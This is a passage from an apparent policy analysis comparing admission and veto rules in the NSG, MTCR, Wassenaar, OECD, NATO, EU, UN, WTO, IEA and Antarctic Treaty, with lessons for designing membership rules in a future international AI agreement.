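China is a large supplier whose interest in joining more of the clubs faded after it applied and failed to get in. It joined the NSG in 2004 and applied to the MTCR the same year, but the MTCR's members did not admit it. SIPRI reports that China also applied to the Australia Group and to Wassenaar, and that all three applications stalled because members were worried about its arms and technology exports. However, a diplomatic source in Vienna told the South China Morning Post that China had "never actually applied" to Wassenaar.

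China's foreign ministry says the country has drawn on the clubs' control lists, and some of its drone controls come from Wassenaar's list. But China has also built its own system. Since 2023 it has controlled exports of critical minerals, going well beyond anything the clubs have agreed on, and has used these controls to retaliate against American tariffs and to punish Japan for remarks about Taiwan. SIPRI suggests that the clubs review China's old applications, in the hope that involvement would draw its controls back towards the common lists.

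Earlier admission probably would not have prevented this. When China joined the NSG, it told members it would keep supplying fuel to two reactors in Pakistan but did not mention plans to build more. In 2010 it announced two more reactors there and claimed an earlier agreement covered them. The United States has disputed that claim ever since, and China has kept building. Membership did not bring China's exports into line with the group's rules, and it gave China a veto over India's admission.

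The MTCR's record does not make refusal look principled either. Hibbs reports that its members stretched their guidelines to admit Brazil, Ukraine and South Korea without requiring them to give up offensive missiles. Early on, the members had agreed that transparent admission criteria would not be practicable. The Chinese government could reasonably conclude that the members' view of an applicant mattered more than what the applicant exported.

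Adherence lets a club extend its rules to more countries without giving them a vote. Albania and Montenegro declared unilateral adherence to the Australia Group in 2025, the first countries to do so since Kazakhstan in 2015, according to the chair's statement (Australia Group, 2026). Both have waited years to join Wassenaar, but no Australia Group member had to approve their adherence, and neither can block the group's decisions.

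Governments have made only three such declarations in eleven years, which suggests that few see much advantage in a formal promise that brings no seat, particularly when they can copy the public lists without promising anything. India's promise in 2008 was different because reactors and fuel came with it. If the members of an AI agreement wanted a third frontier state to follow its rules before they could agree to admit it, they would probably need to offer something comparable, such as access to chips. They would also need inspections, since a declaration alone does not show whether the state is complying.

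### The case for consensus

Defenders of the clubs argue that consensus keeps the major suppliers participating. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in the NSG without interruption, and a participant told Hibbs that they had an understanding to keep their politics out of it. Consensus was easy for them because neither wanted more nuclear-armed states. The group also met rarely, and not at all between 1978 and 1991. Those years show that rivals can work together in a consensus body when they already agree on its purpose, but they don't show that the consensus rule produces that agreement.

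A better argument is that the clubs' decisions are not binding, so a member that lost a vote could decline to apply the result. Had Wassenaar outvoted Russia on quantum computers, Russia would hardly have written the control into its own law. The willing states would have ended up with roughly the controls they have since adopted on their own. On this view, the veto delayed those controls by several years and deprived the willing states of a common list that other countries could copy, but it did not cause Russia's noncompliance. The argument would be much weaker for a binding AI treaty with inspectors, whose members would have to obey decisions they had voted against.

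Members do not always apply what they have agreed to. Russia supplied fuel in 2001 for two Indian reactors at Tarapur, citing a safety exception in the NSG's guidelines. Nearly all the other members considered this a violation, and Russia suspended the supply in 2004, so their disapproval may have had some effect. In 2006, with the American agreement with India under way, Russia invoked the same exception and hardly any members objected.

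Consensus also does not guarantee that a powerful member will stay engaged. According to SIPRI, the US Department of Commerce reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025. The United States kept its seat and veto, but the club lost much of its usual leader's expertise.

SIPRI still thinks the clubs are worth preserving. It points out that governments used Wassenaar to work out the controls on quantum computers and semiconductors that they later adopted nationally. Its review of 2025, *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, found no significant effort to dismantle the existing arrangements, which suggests that many governments agree.

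Consensus also protects old commitments. Hibbs expects it to deter members from weakening the guidelines for their own advantage, at least in the short term, since Russia or China would need everyone's agreement to remove a control. That protection matters most when the technology changes slowly. Reactors and heavy water have changed little since the NSG published its first list in 1978. A list of advanced chips, or a computing threshold for frontier models, can be out of date within a couple of years, so a member that blocks every update can weaken the controls without removing any of them.

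## The OECD and other bodies that admit by unanimity

The export-control clubs have almost stopped growing under consensus. The OECD's admission rule is stricter, because a member can hold up an applicant just by staying silent, yet the organisation has grown from 20 states in 1961 to 38. Its members also use their vetoes, and one has opposed applicants because of disputes over a secondary school and an oil company.

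Article 16 of the OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960) requires unanimity to admit a member, except that "for any particular case the Council may unanimously decide to permit abstention". A member that would rather not vote for an applicant can therefore abstain only if every other member agrees. Otherwise it has to vote yes or block the admission.

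Abstention also works differently for ordinary decisions than for admissions. Under Article 6, a member may abstain from a decision, which then binds only the other members. If this rule applied to admissions, some governments could treat a state as a member while others did not. Article 16 prevents this by making an admission binding on all members, including any that abstained.

The OECD's founders did not need unanimity to launch the organisation. Article 14 gave all 20 signatories until 30 September 1961 to ratify, after which fifteen ratifications were enough. A reluctant government could delay the start by a few months but could not prevent it. The founders thus avoided a problem seen in Detemple and Kosfeld's experiment, where larger groups of students seldom managed to start anything by unanimous vote.

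### From application to membership

The Council makes three decisions on each applicant, according to the OECD's *Framework for the Consideration of Prospective Members* (2017). It first decides whether to open talks, either at a government's request or on its own initiative. The secretary-general collects evidence on the applicant, such as its progress towards joining the convention against bribing foreign officials, its membership of a forum on exchanging tax information and its ability to supply data for OECD publications. The members do not have to follow the evidence.

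If the members agree to open talks, the Council adopts a roadmap of the reviews the applicant must pass. Technical committees (25 for the current European candidates) then compare the applicant's laws and practices with OECD standards, and each gives the Council a formal opinion. *Accession to the OECD*, a guide from Business at OECD, which represents employers at the organisation, notes that the members may add terms "of a more political nature". In its third decision, the Council votes unanimously to invite the applicant, which joins by depositing an accession document with the French government.

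Latvia completed this process in just over three years. The Council opened talks on 29 May 2013 and adopted the roadmap that October, according to the accession documents on Likumi.lv, Latvia's online legislation database. Latvia accepted the obligations of membership in April 2016 and joined on 1 July.

The committees usually work by mutual agreement as well, so a member can stop an applicant long before the final vote. With 25 opinions and three Council decisions, each of the 38 members has 28 chances to object. If each member independently had a 99.9% chance of agreeing each time, the applicant would have about a one-in-three chance of getting through without an objection.

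### Who has joined

Most applicants have met some objection, but those that reached the stage of formal talks have nearly always got in.

| Years of entry | New members | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 20 founders: 18 European states, the United States and Canada | 20 |
| 1964–1973 | Japan, Finland, Australia, New Zealand | 24 |
| 1994–2000 | Mexico, Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland, South Korea, Slovakia | 30 |
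| 2010 | Chile, Slovenia, Israel, Estonia | 34 |
| 2016–2021 | Latvia, Lithuania, Colombia, Costa Rica | 38 |

Vetoes do not explain the gap in OECD admissions between 1973 and 1994. By 1973 the OECD seemed to include every democracy that mattered in the world market, according to *A Strategy for Enlargement and Outreach* (Noboru, 2004), a report by the Japanese ambassador who chaired the members' discussions on enlargement. Interest in membership revived when the Cold War ended and former communist countries wanted to show that they now belonged among the market democracies.

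In 2007 the Council opened talks with Chile, Estonia, Israel, Slovenia and Russia. The first four joined in 2010. The Council put Russia's talks on hold in 2014, the year it annexed Crimea, and ended them in February 2022, just after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Colombia and Latvia started talks in 2013, and Costa Rica and Lithuania in 2015. Costa Rica, which joined in May 2021, is the most recent member.

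Eight of the nine states that began membership talks between 2007 and 2015 are now members. This makes the unanimity rule look less restrictive than it is, because members mostly refuse a state by not opening talks with it. Sixteen countries had expressed an interest in joining by 2004, according to Noboru, but only five began talks in 2007. Another six governments applied in writing in the year before June 2017. The Council did not open talks with Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Peru and Romania until 25 January 2022, the date given in Romania Insider's *Romania closer to OECD accession after 18th approval*.

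The OECD's *Participation Plan* for its Trade Committee dates the accession roadmaps of five of the eight candidates to June 2022 and Argentina's to March 2024, after a change of government in Argentina. Indonesia received its roadmap three days after Argentina, and Thailand received one in June 2024. All eight were still candidates when ministers met in June 2026 (Radio Romania International, 2026), and none had joined by early December.

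### Why only some decisions moved to majority voting

By the early 2000s some members wanted to admit many more states. Ten countries were about to join the European Union, and some delegations thought they could not ignore that six of them were outside the OECD. Others feared that admitting every applicant would fill the organisation with members from one region and that governments elsewhere would lose interest in it. The secretary-general warned that committees were already at or near their limit with 30 members, and his staff suggested a ceiling of 40 to 45.

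Members also disagreed about what sort of state they needed. They settled on four criteria. Two of these, "like-mindedness" and being a "significant player", define an applicant's eligibility. Noboru acknowledges that the two can conflict, since admitting a large but different economy might dilute the members' shared values. He argues that the OECD still needs such states, mainly so that members can influence policies that affect their own prosperity. Founders of an AI agreement would have the same reason to want a third frontier state, even if it agreed with them on little.

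The OECD's members unanimously agreed that decision-making had to improve before the organisation could enlarge. Consensus was no longer working well in certain areas, and adding members with less in common would make it harder. After a year of negotiations led by the Danish ambassador, the Council agreed in April 2004 to try majority voting for two years. Chairs still had to seek consensus first. If that failed, 60% of the members could decide, unless three or more members that together paid at least a quarter of the main budget objected.

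A proposal needed votes from 18 of the 30 members. No member could block it alone, but the United States, which paid about a quarter of the budget, could do so with two allies. The trial covered only whether to continue or abolish committees and how to divide the budget, whose total the members still set by consensus.

The OECD has kept unanimity for admitting members, partly for a legal reason. Article 6 of its convention lets members agree unanimously to decide "special cases" another way, but Article 16, which covers admission, allows no exception to unanimity apart from permitted abstention. Admitting members by majority vote would require amending the convention, and governments would have to ratify the amendment.

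They also had little political reason to want one, because admitting a member, unlike voting on a budget, is close to permanent. Noboru found most members agreed that admission is "ultimately and fundamentally a political decision". The founders of an AI agreement could similarly let a majority update technical thresholds while keeping a stricter rule for admission, but they would need to write this into the agreement at the start.

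### Demands that fit the organisation's purpose

Many of the demands on applicants concern the OECD's own work. Chile made companies criminally liable for bribery and opened bank records to the tax authorities before it joined in 2010. Members have an interest in both because companies that bribe officials compete unfairly with those that don't, and tax authorities depend on one another for information.

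Commercial complaints are harder to classify. American trade officials used the OECD accession process to press Colombia over its rules on truck imports and pharmaceuticals. Those rules fell within the Trade Committee's remit, but American exporters also wanted them changed, which fits Neumayer's account of the WTO.

Other demands arise from disputes outside the OECD. Hungary declared at a Council meeting that it would support neither Romania nor Croatia, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary withholds support for Croatia, Romania OECD membership bids*. Its complaint against Romania was the closure of a Catholic secondary school attended mostly by Hungarian children. Although the OECD fights bribery, Hungary's complaint against Croatia involved a bribery case. It concerned the Hungarian oil company MOL and Croatia's treatment of its chairman, whom Croatian prosecutors accused of bribing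 a former prime minister, which he denied.

Israel's reported condition on Indonesia's admission is less clear-cut. The two countries had no diplomatic relations, and Israel at first opposed opening accession talks. According to a letter quoted by Israeli newspapers in April 2024, Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, told Israel's foreign minister that the Council had agreed that Indonesia must establish relations with every member before any decision to admit it. An Israeli official said that Indonesia had accepted the condition, but Indonesia's foreign ministry replied that it had no plans for relations with Israel.

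Both accounts could be partly right, because the Council may have set a condition that Indonesia had not accepted. The evidence for the condition is a leaked letter, and the only source for Indonesia's consent is an unnamed official. In May 2025 President Prabowo said that Indonesia would recognise Israel once Israel recognised a Palestinian state, which suggests that his government had not already agreed.

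One argument for the condition is that OECD members review one another's policies in committee, which depends on mutual trust, according to Noboru's report. But officials can sit on the same committee without their countries exchanging ambassadors. Colombia, a member since 2020, broke off relations with Israel in May 2024 and kept its seat. If the newspapers were right, members were asking of an applicant something they did not ask of one another. In 2004, some delegations had objected to accession standards that existing members could not meet. An AI agreement could limit the veto on the same principle, letting members refuse an applicant only for failing to meet an obligation that also bound them.

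### Croatia's three objectors

Croatia applied to the OECD in 2017 and has met objections from at least three members. Besides Hungary, Slovenia blocked the application because Croatia refused to carry out an arbitration ruling on their border, as Total Croatia News' *Ambassador* reported in 2020. The article also covers a Croatian newspaper's claim that the United States was opposed too, possibly over corruption, discrimination against minorities and the restitution of Jewish and Serb Orthodox property. The American ambassador denied this and said that members discuss applicants in confidence. An applicant may therefore not know who is blocking it or what would change that member's mind.

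By 2026 the Croatian government expected the country to join the OECD before the end of the year. Croatia had brought its laws and practices into line with 272 OECD legal instruments and closed its reviews in 21 of the 25 committees, according to Oslobođenje's *Nova odluka Washingtona, SAD blokirale ulazak Hrvatske u OECD* (2026). But the Trade Committee had put off its vote on Croatia in March 2025 because of American opposition, and on 8 December 2026 the Croatian government confirmed that the block was still in place.

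Croatian and Bosnian newspapers attribute the American objection to Croatia's accession to the trade dispute between the United States and the EU that followed President Trump's tariffs. Penić (2026), in *Potvrđeno Jutarnjem*, also attributes it to American policy towards the EU rather than to any technical failing. Bulgaria and Romania are in the same position as Croatia. Večernji list's *SAD blokira ulazak Hrvatske u OECD, iza svega stoji Trump* reported that Bulgaria's ambassador to the EU said publicly on 30 November that the Trade Committee was still waiting for American consent to all three.

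Romania has even less left to do than Croatia. When it had 23 of the 25 favorable opinions it needs to join the OECD, only Trade and Investment remained (Mediafax, *Ţoiu, after meeting with OECD Secretary General*). The Investment Committee gave its opinion on 2 April 2026, leaving only Trade (Dumitrescu, *Romania receives 24th favorable opinion out of 25 needed to join OECD*). Luca Niculescu, now prime minister, was still assuring Cormann of Romania's commitment in November (ACTMedia, *PM Niculescu*, 2026).

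The three applicants cannot settle a tariff dispute between Washington and Brussels. The EU could offer a concession, but only three of its members would gain seats in return. In an AI agreement, a state with frontier AI developers could similarly delay an applicant's admission to put pressure on the applicant's allies, and improving the applicant's safety laws would not help.

### Allies and neighbours

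NATO and the EU also admit states only with the agreement of every member. Article 10 of the NATO treaty requires unanimity to invite a state. EU governments must agree unanimously to many steps in the negotiations as well as to the accession treaty.

| Applicant and objector | What the objector wanted | What it obtained | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden and Turkey (NATO) | Action against Kurdish militants and the Gülen movement; an end to Swedish limits on arms exports | A stricter terrorism law, arms exports, Swedish support for its EU bid, American fighter jets | May 2022 to January 2024 |
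| Sweden and Hungary (NATO) | An end to Swedish criticism of its democracy | A visit by the Swedish prime minister and a deal to buy four more Gripen jets | Until February 2024 |
| Croatia and Slovenia (EU) | Talks that did not prejudge their sea and land border | An agreement to send the dispute to arbitration | December 2008 to autumn 2009 |
| North Macedonia and Greece (EU) | A new name for the country, then called Macedonia | The new name | 2009 to 2019 |
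| North Macedonia and Bulgaria (EU) | Concessions on history and language, and recognition of Bulgarians in its constitution | EU backing for the constitutional demand | Since November 2020 |

Sweden and Finland applied to NATO together in May 2022 and made the same agreement with Turkey that June. Finland joined in April 2023, but Sweden did not join until March 2024. Turkey's largest reward came from the United States, which approved the sale of F-16 fighters three days after the Turkish parliament voted for Sweden. The sale is close to the side payment in Schneider and Urpelainen's model.

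But the reform that Turkey obtained did little for the United States or for NATO as a whole. It was also only partly a result of the veto, because before Sweden applied, its parliament had already begun the constitutional change that made a tougher terrorism law possible. The allies wanted Sweden for its position on the Baltic, so Turkey could demand concessions for its approval. Members of an AI agreement that admits by unanimity could do the same if a state with a leading AI company applied.

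An applicant may not keep a promise after it is admitted, as happened with Croatia's agreement to arbitrate with Slovenia. Croatia joined the EU in 2013 and withdrew from the arbitration two years later, after recordings showed improper contact between the Slovenian arbitrator and a Slovenian official. The tribunal ruled anyway in 2017, and Croatia rejected the ruling. Slovenia could no longer block Croatia's EU accession, so it used its veto at the OECD.

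North Macedonia's experience shows that an applicant that satisfies one objector may still face another. It changed its name, a far greater concession than any OECD committee would ask for, and Greece dropped its objection. The country joined NATO in 2020, but Bulgaria then blocked the opening of its EU talks. In 2022 the EU adopted a compromise that made progress depend on a constitutional amendment, which the government elected in 2024 refused to make on those terms.

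Some blocked applications have several objectors, as Euronews' *Eight EU countries oppose opening next accession cluster for Serbia* (2026) reports. If the other 19 members were all in favour, a simple two-thirds rule would still let Serbia proceed, since it would require only 18 of 27 votes.

### How much reform unanimity produces

Schneider and Urpelainen argue that applicants reform more when they cannot tell what a reluctant member will accept. The OECD provides some support for this. Romania won the Investment Committee's approval more than a year after the United States began to hold up the Trade Committee's vote on Croatia, and Croatia has kept working on its remaining reviews. Neither country knows when the United States might lift its objection, and both have reason to be ready if it does.

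However, the OECD's committees could probably obtain much of the same reform under a two-thirds rule. The roadmap lists the standards an applicant must meet, and an applicant that failed to meet them would lose votes under either rule. Isolating the effect of unanimity would require comparing the OECD with a body that had the same committees but voted by majority, and none exists. The Council also favours applicants that were going to reform anyway. Among other things, it considers a government's commitment to using accession to drive domestic reforms, and many governments seek membership partly because it helps them push unpopular laws through parliament.

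The cases support only the narrower claim that a veto can extract a change when the objector wants something the applicant's government can deliver, as Greece did. Whether that change serves the organisation depends on the objector. Turkey, Hungary and Greece mainly pursued national interests, and the applicants cannot resolve the American objection of 2026 through reform. The sponsor in Schneider and Urpelainen's account is a powerful member that wants the applicant admitted and can compensate the reluctant member. When the powerful member is itself the objector, nobody else may be able to offer it enough to withdraw its objection.

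Applicants put up with all this because they want the benefits of membership. NATO offers protection against attack, and the EU offers a large market and generous funds. OECD membership brings less money, but governments value it as a mark of good policy that reassures investors. Joining the OECD was one of Croatia's main remaining strategic goals after it adopted the euro and entered the border-free Schengen area.

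Frontier AI developers' home states may be much less eager to join an AI agreement, because they would benefit from the other members' restraint without joining. The OECD has already had this difficulty with large economies. In 2007 it set out to strengthen ties with Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa "with a view to possible membership". Brazil and Indonesia have become candidates, but China, India and South Africa have never applied. These three can attend many OECD meetings and adopt the standards that suit them without asking 38 governments for consent.

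## Bodies that admit by majority vote or in tiers

If the OECD admitted members by majority vote, Croatia could join without the consent of any particular government. Several large bodies have formal admission rules that don't require unanimity. The UN and the WTO admit states by two-thirds votes, the International Energy Agency (IEA) does so by majority, and any UN member can accede to the Antarctic Treaty without a vote. But in all four, a single government can still block an applicant at another stage.

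| Body | Where no member can block alone | Where one member can |
|---|---|---|
| UN | Two-thirds vote of the General Assembly | Security Council recommendation, if the objector is a permanent member |
| WTO | Two-thirds vote on the terms of entry | The search for consensus that comes before any vote |
| IEA | Majority vote of the Governing Board | Entry to the OECD, or a change to the IEA's eligibility criterion |
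| Antarctic Treaty | Accession by a UN member | Recognition as a state with a vote |

### Deadlock at the United Nations

Until 1965 the Security Council had eleven members. Seven had to vote to recommend an applicant before the General Assembly could admit it, and any of the five permanent members could veto the recommendation.

Four states joined the United Nations in 1946, but EBSCO's *United Nations Admits Sixteen New Members* lists only five more (Pakistan, Yemen, Burma, Israel and Indonesia) before a deal ended the deadlock in December 1955. The Soviet Union vetoed applicants backed by the West. The United States did not need its veto, because it could usually count on enough Security Council members to deny Soviet allies the seven votes required for admission.

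In September 1952 ten of the Security Council's eleven members voted to admit Libya, Japan, Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos, but the Soviet delegate, Jacob Malik, vetoed all five. According to TIME's *United Nations Five More Nyets*, he offered to stop vetoing eight other Western-backed applicants, including Italy and Austria, if the Council admitted Albania, Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania and Mongolia, but the Council refused.

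Abolishing the veto would have ended this deadlock for Italy and Japan, but the Soviet allies would still have been short of the seven votes they needed. The veto kept qualified states waiting for years, but it also gave the Soviet Union something to trade for its allies' admission.

### Why the 1948 opinion did not end the bargaining

The International Court of Justice had already considered the kind of trade Malik offered. The General Assembly had asked it whether a member that agrees an applicant meets the UN Charter's conditions may still make its vote depend on the admission of other states. In *Conditions of Admission of a State to Membership in the United Nations* (1948), the court answered no by nine votes to six.

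The majority reasoned that the conditions in Article 4 of the Charter, such as being peace-loving, are a complete list. If members could add to it, their power to refuse applicants would have no limit. A demand that another country enter at the same time is unrelated to the applicant's qualifications and prevents members from judging each application on its merits.

But the court left governments considerable freedom. It ruled only on the reasons that members state for their votes, and said their actual reasons were "subject to no control". It also allowed members to consider any political factor that they could reasonably and in good faith connect with the Charter's conditions, which it called "very wide and elastic". A government that wanted a trade could therefore vote against an applicant and say that the applicant was not peace-loving. The opinion was also advisory, not binding.

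The Assembly then tried to get around the Council by asking the International Court of Justice, in *Competence of the General Assembly for the Admission of New Members* (1949), whether it could admit a state that the Council had not recommended. The court answered in 1950 that the Assembly could not.

By 1955 most governments preferred a political bargain on membership to strict application of Article 4. On 8 December the Assembly voted 52 to 2, with 5 abstentions, to ask the Council to consider all eighteen applicants that were not divided countries. According to the United Nations yearbook for that year, Cuba had tried to add references to Article 4 and the 1948 opinion, but a committee rejected its amendments by about 38 votes to 7. Australia's delegate said openly that the plan rested on political necessity and sacrificed Article 4, but thought it worthwhile. The United States also disliked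 the plan, but an American document published by the State Department's Office of the Historian warned that any member seen to be blocking an overall solution would incur the ill will of most of the others.

The Soviet Union did not trust the other side to keep its part of the bargain, so it first proposed that the Assembly finish admitting each country before the Council voted on the next one, to rule out "accidents or surprises". The Council instead voted separately on each name in a joint list, and on 13 December the bargain collapsed. China, whose seat the Nationalist government in Taiwan still held, vetoed Mongolia, and the Soviet Union vetoed fifteen of the others. Albania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania had each received enough votes, but when the Council voted on a list of just those four, only the Soviet Union supported it. The Western members evidently also regarded the applicants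 as a package.

The next day the Soviet Union withdrew its vetoes and proposed the list without Mongolia and Japan. The Council approved the other sixteen by 8 votes to none, with 3 abstentions, and the Assembly admitted them that evening, raising the UN's membership from 60 to 76. Japan, which ten of the eleven Council members supported, had to wait another year because the Soviet Union wanted Mongolia admitted alongside it. Mongolia joined in 1961.

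Voting on each country separately made the package look compatible with the court's opinion and allowed France, which had abstained in the Assembly out of concern for the Charter, to vote in favour in the Council. Britain's delegate promised to judge the candidates with "the utmost limit of benevolence", which in effect weakened the eligibility criteria. This did little harm to an organisation meant to include nearly every state. It would do much more harm to an AI agreement that required working inspections before entry if members waived that requirement for a whole group of applicants at once.

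Since then, permanent members have mostly delayed applicants for short periods. China vetoed Bangladesh in 1972 and the United States vetoed Angola and Vietnam in the mid-1970s, and all three joined within about two years of their first veto. Palestine is the main exception. It applied in 2011, and the United States vetoed its application in April 2024 despite twelve votes in favour. Imseis's *On membership of the United Nations and the State of Palestine* describes universal membership as a foundation of the organisation.

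Limiting the veto to five members greatly improves an applicant's chances. If each veto-holder independently has a 98% chance of accepting an applicant, as assumed earlier, the applicant would get through about 90% of the time with five veto-holders, compared with about 2% of the time with 193. But the five are also the states most likely to quarrel over an applicant's alliances, so a contested applicant's true chance is lower than 90%.

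### Two-thirds on paper at the World Trade Organization

Under Article XII of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization (WTO)* (1994), a two-thirds majority of the members can approve an applicant's terms of entry. Members held a ballot on Ecuador's accession, the first under the new organisation. *Ecuador's Accession for Ballot* (Raghavan, 1995) reports that they had until the end of August 1995 to vote by post, and that 70 of the 105 members had to accept.

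That November, WTO members agreed to seek consensus on future accessions and to vote only if that failed. Van den Bossche, in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*, counts Ecuador's accession among the very few decisions WTO members have taken by vote. He explains that members value consensus highly and expect one another to block it only when a vital national interest is at stake. Consensus is also less work in routine cases, because a government that ignores a postal ballot in effect votes no.

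Russia's accession shows that one WTO member can hold up a contested application, although the written rule gives no member a veto. Russia applied in 1993, and Georgia, which applied three years later, joined first, in 2000. In August 2008 the two countries fought a war over Abkhazia and South Ossetia, breakaway regions of Georgia that Russia then recognised as independent. Georgia blocked Russia's accession for the next three years. DW's *Home stretch* (2011) reported as fact that any member could veto an applicant. Under the written rule, 102 of the WTO's 153 members in 2011 could have admitted Russia over Georgia's objection.

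Russia had been negotiating for fifteen years before its war with Georgia, so Georgia accounts for only part of the delay. Even with a vote at the end, Russia would still have had to negotiate with the working party, whose members, according to Neumayer, often take part to protect their own trade.

Georgia wanted monitors to check all trade crossing the Abkhaz and South Ossetian sections of its border with Russia. Civil.ge, a Georgian news site, published an argument that this followed from the WTO's principles of transparency and uniform customs rules. Switzerland, which had represented Georgia's interests in Russia since the war, mediated from March 2011. That November the two governments signed an agreement that cleared Russia's way into the WTO, according to the Swiss government's *Successful mediation between Russia and Georgia by Switzerland* (2011). OSW's *Russian-Georgian compromise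 allows Russia's accession to WTO* (2011) reports that the two sides would exchange customs data electronically and that a private company chosen by the Swiss would monitor three trade corridors. Russia joined in August 2012.

The veto won Georgia a concession on customs, which fall within the WTO's remit, but did not change who controlled the territory. The two governments also disagreed about what the agreement meant. Alexseev (2012) found that Russian officials presented it as a step towards international recognition of the two regions' independence, the opposite of what Georgia wanted.

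A group of 102 members could have outvoted Georgia, but any government that helped would have weakened its own protection in later disputes, perhaps over matters more important to it than Russia's entry. This is why members keep to consensus even when most of them find it inconvenient. The written rules also protect the practice. *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (Naidu, 2026) describes the article on consensus, and the one on adding plurilateral agreements to the WTO's rulebook, as "doubly locked", because both require consensus to operate and amending either requires every member's acceptance. Members that want to go ahead as a smaller group within the WTO therefore need the consent of the others, unlike the states that bypassed Russia on quantum computers.

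### The filter outside the International Energy Agency

Sixteen industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, to share oil in an emergency. Its founding treaty, the Agreement on an International Energy Program, requires members to hold stocks equal to 90 days of net oil imports. Under Article 71, the Governing Board decides on accession by majority. Each country has the same number of general votes, plus votes based on its oil consumption. A majority requires 60% of the combined votes and half of the general votes, so even the United States cannot block an applicant alone.

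But the same article allows only OECD members to join, and every OECD member has a veto there. Iceland, an OECD member that has never joined the IEA, could keep a country out of the IEA by blocking its admission to the OECD. If Israel's reported condition stops Indonesia from joining the OECD, Indonesia will also remain ineligible for the IEA, although the dispute has nothing to do with oil.

India is the most important case. It is one of the world's three largest oil consumers, has never applied to the OECD, and asked for full IEA membership in October 2023. The IEA members' ministers agreed in February 2024 to start discussions, but India was still not a member two years later. To become one, it needs either to join the OECD, which requires the consent of every OECD member, or to have the IEA's founding treaty amended, which under Article 73 requires the consent of every IEA member.

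In the meantime the agency has used a lower tier, association status, which it began to offer in 2015. Association countries can take part in its meetings, data work and training but have no vote. China was among the first to accept, and India followed in 2017. Brazil and South Africa have the same status. By the agency's count, members and association countries together account for more than three-quarters of world energy consumption, compared with less than 40% for the members in 2015. But association countries have no duty to hold emergency stocks or share oil, so the agency's founding obligations still cover a much smaller share of consumption.

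An AI agreement could easily reproduce this structure by limiting membership to states in the OECD or another existing group. Its founders could then advertise a majority rule even though another organisation decided by unanimity which states were eligible.

### Antarctica: easy to join, hard to get a vote

Only 29 of the 58 parties to *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), known as the Consultative Parties, make decisions. The twelve original signatories hold that status permanently. Under Article IX, a state that joins later is entitled to it for as long as it conducts substantial research in Antarctica, for example by building a station or sending an expedition.

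The word "entitled" in the Antarctic Treaty suggests that a state doing enough research has a right to take part, but the treaty does not specify who judges the research. Pannatier (1994), in *Acquisition of consultative status under the Antarctic Treaty*, traces the procedure for deciding this to 1977, when Poland became the first state to claim consultative status. According to Shibata (2024), in *The law, politics and science in the Consultative Party acknowledgement process*, Britain saw the decision as an admission, and the United States saw it as acknowledging a fact. The wording followed the American view, but the parties also decided that they must all agree to an acknowledgement, which gave each the veto it would have had under a strict admission rule. Pannatier cites a legal scholar's view that this procedure is hard to reconcile with the treaty.

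For decades the veto did little damage to the Antarctic Treaty system. Brazil and India gained consultative status in September 1983, while developing countries were attacking the system at the UN as an exclusive club. Neither had a station in Antarctica, and India had joined the treaty less than a month earlier. In 1989 the parties turned down Ecuador and the Netherlands, but both succeeded a year later, after Ecuador had opened a station.

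The Czech Republic made the last successful claim to consultative status, in 2014. Since then Venezuela, Belarus and Canada have each failed several times, according to *Attainment of consultative status by parties to the Antarctic Treaty* (Hughes, Gray and Ager, 2024). The paper compares the academic output of recent entrants with that of ten states outside the deciding group, and concludes that the very low output accepted more than twenty years ago is no longer enough. Higher standards would explain some refusals, but they do not explain the contrast between Belarus and Canada very well.

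| | Belarus | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Acceded | 2006 | 1988 |
| Claimed consultative status | 2019 | 2021 |
| Research | Station built in 2015; 15 seasonal expeditions by 2023 | About 1,500 journal articles by 2023; no dedicated Antarctic infrastructure |
| Main opponents | Ukraine and others | Russia and, in 2022, China |

The two governments reported the research figures to the 2023 meeting themselves, according to the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *ATCM XLV Final Report* (2023). Belarus has done both things the treaty gives as examples of substantial research, but its critics doubt the quality and visibility of its science. Canada has a long publication record, but its critics point to its lack of a station. Because the standard is so loosely defined, an opponent can always name something the applicant lacks.

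The official record first cited politics in 2024, when the report of the parties' meeting in Kochi, India, stated that many parties saw no prospect of agreement on Belarus "under current political circumstances". Evgen Dykyi, who directs Ukraine's National Antarctic Scientific Center, said "Of course, we have blocked this decision", and gave Belarus's support for Russia's war as the reason. Ukraine and some European parties argued that there was a legal basis for this, because aggression anywhere contradicts the treaty's peaceful purpose. Shibata finds the argument extremely tenuous and worries about the precedent, since opponents could use it against any future candidate accused of breaching the UN Charter. The argument also treats newcomers more harshly than incumbents, since Russia started the war and has kept its vote.

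Canada has no part in that dispute, but its application became tied to it. Ferrada (2026), in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, describes how opposition to one of the two applications made opposition to the other more likely. At the Hiroshima meeting in May 2026, Japan, as host, urged the parties to judge each application separately. The *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs confirmed that the parties reached no consensus on Canada, Belarus or a third applicant, Türkiye, though the Lowy Institute's *Antarctic diplomacy hits another iceberg* reports that Türkiye seemed to come close in private negotiations. The parties had put off Colombia's request for procedural reasons. They are due to return to all four in Incheon, South Korea, in May 2027.

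A package deal like the one in 1955 looks unlikely here. Ukraine would have to accept Belarus, and it would gain much less from Canada's vote than Belarus's allies would gain from Belarus's vote. Shelving both Canada and Belarus, as the Security Council shelved Japan and Mongolia, might at least allow Türkiye's admission.

The lower tier preserves much of the Antarctic Treaty's value. Canada and Belarus must keep Antarctica peaceful and open their stations to inspection even without a vote, and since 1983 non-voting states have been able to attend the meetings. A tiered AI agreement could bind a new frontier state on the same terms while members argued about its vote. But under Article VII, only the voting members, called Consultative Parties, may appoint inspectors. A new frontier state would probably refuse to let rivals examine its data centres if it could not examine theirs.

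The Antarctic Treaty gives acceding states a vote only while they do substantial research there, but the parties have never set up a procedure for reviewing whether those states still qualify. Because decisions require consensus, a state under review could block a finding against it. The IAEA, by contrast, chooses the top tier of its Board again every year.

### Outvoting a powerful member

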